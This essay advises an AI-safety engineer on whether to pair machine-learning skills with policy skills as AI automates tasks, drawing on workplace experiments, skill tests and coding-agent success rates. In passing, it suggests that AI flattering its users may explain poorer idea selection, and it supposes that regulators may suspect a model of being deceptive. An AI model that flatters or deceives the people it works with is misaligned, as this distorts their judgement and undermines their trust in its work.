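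Adekoya and colleagues suggest that people who train elsewhere should build a network in the movement, attend its events and work on side projects. They also recommend choosing a thesis on a useful subject, so the student does some good before graduating. 80,000 Hours similarly advises going to conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of one's income. These precautions are sensible and easy to take, but nobody has tested whether they prevent drift. Highly engaged people may stay because of the events and friendships, or they may go to the events because they were more committed to begin with.

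The risk also varies with the kind of training. A policy fellowship would put the engineer among people who talk about AI policy every day, while two more years at a software company would mainly add to their savings. If the engineer chooses the software company, they could decide now which month they will start applying for AI safety jobs and ask a friend in the field to hold them to it.

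## What happens to skill combinations as AI takes over tasks

A second skill can take months or years to learn, and an AI model may already be able to supply much of it. A policy analyst who wants to run a simple test on a language model can ask an AI agent to write the code. If the code works, the analyst doesn't need to be an engineer. When AI replaces a skill in this way, which economists call substitution, someone who spent two years becoming both an analyst and an engineer loses much of their advantage.

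But someone still has to decide which test to run, notice when the result is misleading, and take responsibility for it if a regulator relies on it. A person who knows both fields is well placed to do this, and AI lets them do it for many more projects. In that case AI and the second skill are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more useful.

### Using AI in an unfamiliar field

Which effect is stronger depends on how well people can use AI outside their own field. Suppose an engineer scores 9 in machine learning and 2 in policy, an all-rounder scores 6 in both, and a project's output equals the weaker of the two skills. AI can raise either person's score in a field to its own level. The table compares two cases. In the first, anyone can use all of the AI's work. In the second, people can only use work up to three points above their own level, because they can't tell whether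 more advanced work is correct.

| AI's level in both fields | Engineer, no limit | All-rounder, no limit | Engineer, with limit | All-rounder, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The all-rounder's four-point lead disappears without the limit. With the limit, the lead falls to one point, then returns to four as AI improves, because only the all-rounder can use the better AI. The engineer could catch up by raising their policy score from 2 to 6, still well below expert level. These numbers are invented, and the limit would disappear if AI became reliable enough for people to accept its work unchecked.

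### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Procter & Gamble, which makes household products, normally develops new products in small teams that mix research and commercial staff. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, its employees worked on real problems from their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

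*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 776 people. The figures here come from the final 2026 version, which covers 791.

| Condition | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 higher | 7.7% |
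| Pair, with AI | 0.39 higher | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones. This difference disappeared with AI, and the more technical proposals were no better or worse than the others.

AI raised quality by 0.37 for individuals but by only about 0.15 for pairs, and the gain for pairs could be due to chance. This is good evidence that AI substitutes for a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take it as a rough sign that 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI replacing what a colleague would have contributed.

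The findings on judgement are less favourable to AI. Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, and people with AI about 37%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because AI flatters its users, or because people understand ideas less well when they didn't develop them alone. The AI users still produced better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with.

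Many participants also took more than three quarters of their final text from AI, so the two departments' proposals may have become similar because the same model wrote much of both. If so, the result shows that AI can supply the other department's point of view, but not that a chemist who used it learned to recognise a bad marketing plan.

Pairs working with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, with a chance of about 15%. Two people working separately with AI would have had about the same chance of producing at least one such proposal, although somebody would then have to recognise the better of the two.

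The participants had worked at the company for about 11 years on average, so even the chemists knew a lot about its customers. They also produced only proposals, which nobody had to turn into products during the study. A test for dangerous capabilities has to work, and an official who relies on a persuasive but faulty one may not discover the fault until after an accident.

### Experiments in other workplaces

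Researchers at Georgetown and Oxford have registered a trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, that also compares individuals and teams with and without AI. It runs until February 2027, but other experiments have already tested parts of this question.

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked staff at a British financial firm to plan and write articles for its website, a job normally done by web analysts. Marketing specialists did related work, while the software developers and data scientists had no experience of anything similar. With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports that the finished articles scored 3.96 out of 5 for the web analysts, 3.92 for the marketing specialists, and 3.42 for the developers and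 data scientists.

The technologists had the same AI tools, but they often made the drafts worse. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how they shortened articles too much and cut calls to action they considered unnecessary. One data scientist removed large parts of a draft because he preferred clear and direct articles. An engineer editing a memo might likewise delete a paragraph listing the committee members who will object, because it has nothing to do with the technology.

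This fits the version of the arithmetic in which judgement limits what people can use. The study was small, with 78 participants and only 12 web analysts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The technologists might also have done better by leaving the drafts unchanged. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a finding that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Someone who knows little about a field therefore needs to know when to defer to AI, which is hard to learn without feedback from someone who knows the field better.

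A three-month experiment at a European technology firm found signs of both effects. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* covers 316 employees, some of whom received an AI assistant that could draw on the firm's information. Generalists gained most in completed projects, while specialists gained most as sources of knowledge for their colleagues. Access to AI therefore didn't stop people from consulting human experts.

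Adding a second person can also fail to help once everyone has AI. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool. Pairs required to follow a set procedure for using it together produced worse documents, and far fewer of them, than pairs who could use it as they liked. Coordination still takes effort, and a badly designed procedure can increase the effort needed.

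### Four tests for a skill

For people deciding what to learn, 80,000 Hours suggests four tests in its 2026 guide. It recommends skills that are valuable today and pass at least two of them:

- **The skill is hard to automate.** The work may be messy, take a long time to show results, or require a human for legal or social reasons.
- **People need it to deploy AI.** Examples include specifying work for AI agents, checking it for errors and building data centres.
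- **It produces something people would use far more of if it were cheaper.** Most people would take more holidays at a tenth of the price, but they wouldn't file more tax returns.
- **It is hard for others to learn.** Otherwise newcomers quickly bring the price down.

Todd (2025) explains the economics behind these tests in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*. A skill gains value when AI is a poor substitute for it, it complements AI, demand for its output rises sharply as prices fall, and the supply of workers who have it grows slowly as pay rises.

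A skill can keep gaining value until AI takes over its last tasks. Suppose a project consists of 100 one-hour tasks. If AI does 50 of them, a person can finish twice as many projects in the same time. If it does 90, they can finish ten times as many, and if it does 99, a hundred times as many. An employer who wants more projects should be willing to pay a great deal for someone who can do the one remaining task, but will no longer need that person once AI can do it too.

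Bank clerks went through a milder version of this. Cash machines cut the number of clerks per American branch from 21 to 13, but they also made branches much cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. It fell after customers began to bank online. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has modelled the same pattern for the whole economy. In its model, if AI eventually does every task, wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then collapse. If people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, wages keep rising.

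The same reasoning applies to a pair of skills. If AI can do everything an engineer does, a person with both engineering and policy skills is no more valuable than a policy specialist. If AI can do only 90% of the engineering, someone who can do both the remaining 10% and the policy work may be much more valuable than before.

The tests are more useful for comparing skills than for predicting when one will lose its value. They combine economic research with 80,000 Hours' own judgement about what will be hard for AI, and such judgements have a poor record. In 2017, experts expected social skills and creativity to be the hardest to automate, but people now use AI for therapy and for writing poems.

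### Coding and research in late 2026

AI can already do much of the engineering in AI research, but its success varies greatly by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents affect its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

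At these success rates, someone who can check an agent's work gains a lot. For example, a person with 100 three-hour tasks could check each of the agent's attempts in 15 minutes and redo only the wrong ones.

| Agent's success rate | Total hours, including checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 300 | – |
| 25% | 250 | 17% |
| 46% | 187 | 38% |
| 79% | 88 | 71% |

Someone who can't check an AI agent's work has to accept or reject all of it. At a 46% success rate, accepting everything means accepting 54 failures in every 100 tasks, though some would be obvious because the code wouldn't run. As the success rate rises, people who can check the work save more time, but people who can't also make fewer mistakes. If agents eventually fail only once in 10,000 tasks, being able to check will matter much less for ordinary work. It will matter mostly where a single failure could be disastrous.

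Choosing what to work on matters more too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI considers humans "still central to AI development". Using that many agents on the wrong question is expensive, and few nonprofits could afford to try every idea.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to human work, and the leading models scored 65% on average. They also report that when their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job earlier, AI failed at all of his tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported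 that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

While models fall short of that standard, someone still has to find and correct their mistakes, which favours people who know the field. But Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, and models are improving fast. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd mentioned an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. An engineer who relies on having better research judgement than AI may therefore have only a few years to use it.

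### Which half of machine learning with policy is losing scarcity?

Neither half is a single skill, so it helps to compare their parts.

| Kind of work | Machine learning | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI already supplies much of it | Writing code, monitoring experiments | Summarising bills, drafting routine memos |
| AI helps, but someone has to judge the result | Designing a test, deciding whether its result is believable | Choosing wording that is clear and can pass |
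| AI supplies little of it | Taking responsibility for a safety finding | Contacts, officials' trust, authority to negotiate |

The machine-learning half seems to be losing its scarcity faster. Developers can train AI on coding by trial and error because a computer can check the result immediately. Training a model to get a bill through a legislature is much harder because the process may take years and depend on who is in office. Todd's 2025 article listed coding among the skills with an uncertain future and getting things done in government among those likely to gain value, even if many civil service jobs disappear.

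Developers may also be concentrating on the technical half. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks that cover software engineering, AI alignment and legal work but deliberately leave out government. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, so the omission doesn't show that government work is hard to automate. There are no figures for policy work comparable to OpenAI's for research, and AI may be taking over routine policy analysis just as quickly.

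A skill can become less scarce and still be valuable. Machine-learning engineering still does well on the four tests, because companies need it to deploy AI and the parts AI hasn't taken over are hard to learn. Policy does worse on demand, since governments set the number of posts and may not create more when each official gets more done. So the engineer shouldn't abandon engineering, but they have less reason to spend a year becoming a faster programmer and more reason to learn which tests of AI systems can mislead a regulator.

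The two specialists also need different things from each other's field. The policy analyst can have AI write code, and mainly needs enough machine learning to ask how many attempts a model had or whether the test resembles the real danger. The engineer can have AI write the first draft of a memo, but still needs relationships with officials, which AI can't supply. The engineer would therefore gain more from a policy fellowship by meeting people than by practicing writing.

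Several developments could reverse the answer:

- **Officials may refuse to let AI vouch for AI.** If a regulator suspects that a model is deceptive, it has good reason not to rely on a similar model's assessment. Human engineers who can verify a test independently would then stay scarce, even if AI were better at writing one.
- **Officials may consult AI directly.** An adviser who mainly explains laws and options would lose much of their value, while those with formal authority or personal trust would keep theirs.
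- **Engineering progress may stall on the hardest tasks.** If agents still fail at most complex engineering in two years but write excellent policy analysis, the engineering half will be the scarcer one.
- **Many engineers may move into policy.** Policy skill would then be easier to find among engineers, and the combination would be less rare however useful it remained.

AI also makes a second skill easier for the engineer to learn, because it can explain a draft law or a piece of code at any hour, but everyone else gets the same help.

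AI may also make good judgement harder to acquire. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) reports that system administrators, who keep organisations' computers running, now spend more time correcting AI's work and less time solving problems themselves. One thought that AI might complete 60 to 70% of a task, but that the remaining adjustments still took expertise. Some had noticed interns who didn't seem to understand basic concepts. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a trainer who advised people to use AI only within their own expertise, because elsewhere "you cannot review it, you cannot check". If people learn to judge work mainly by doing it, a newcomer who delegates their second skill to AI from the first day may never learn to check the AI's work.

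The engineer can find out with little effort whether they know enough about policy to improve on AI's work. They could ask a model for a short memo on the testing requirements in a current bill, edit it, and send both versions, unlabeled, to a few people who have worked for legislators. If most prefer the unedited version, the engineer should learn more about policy before editing such memos.
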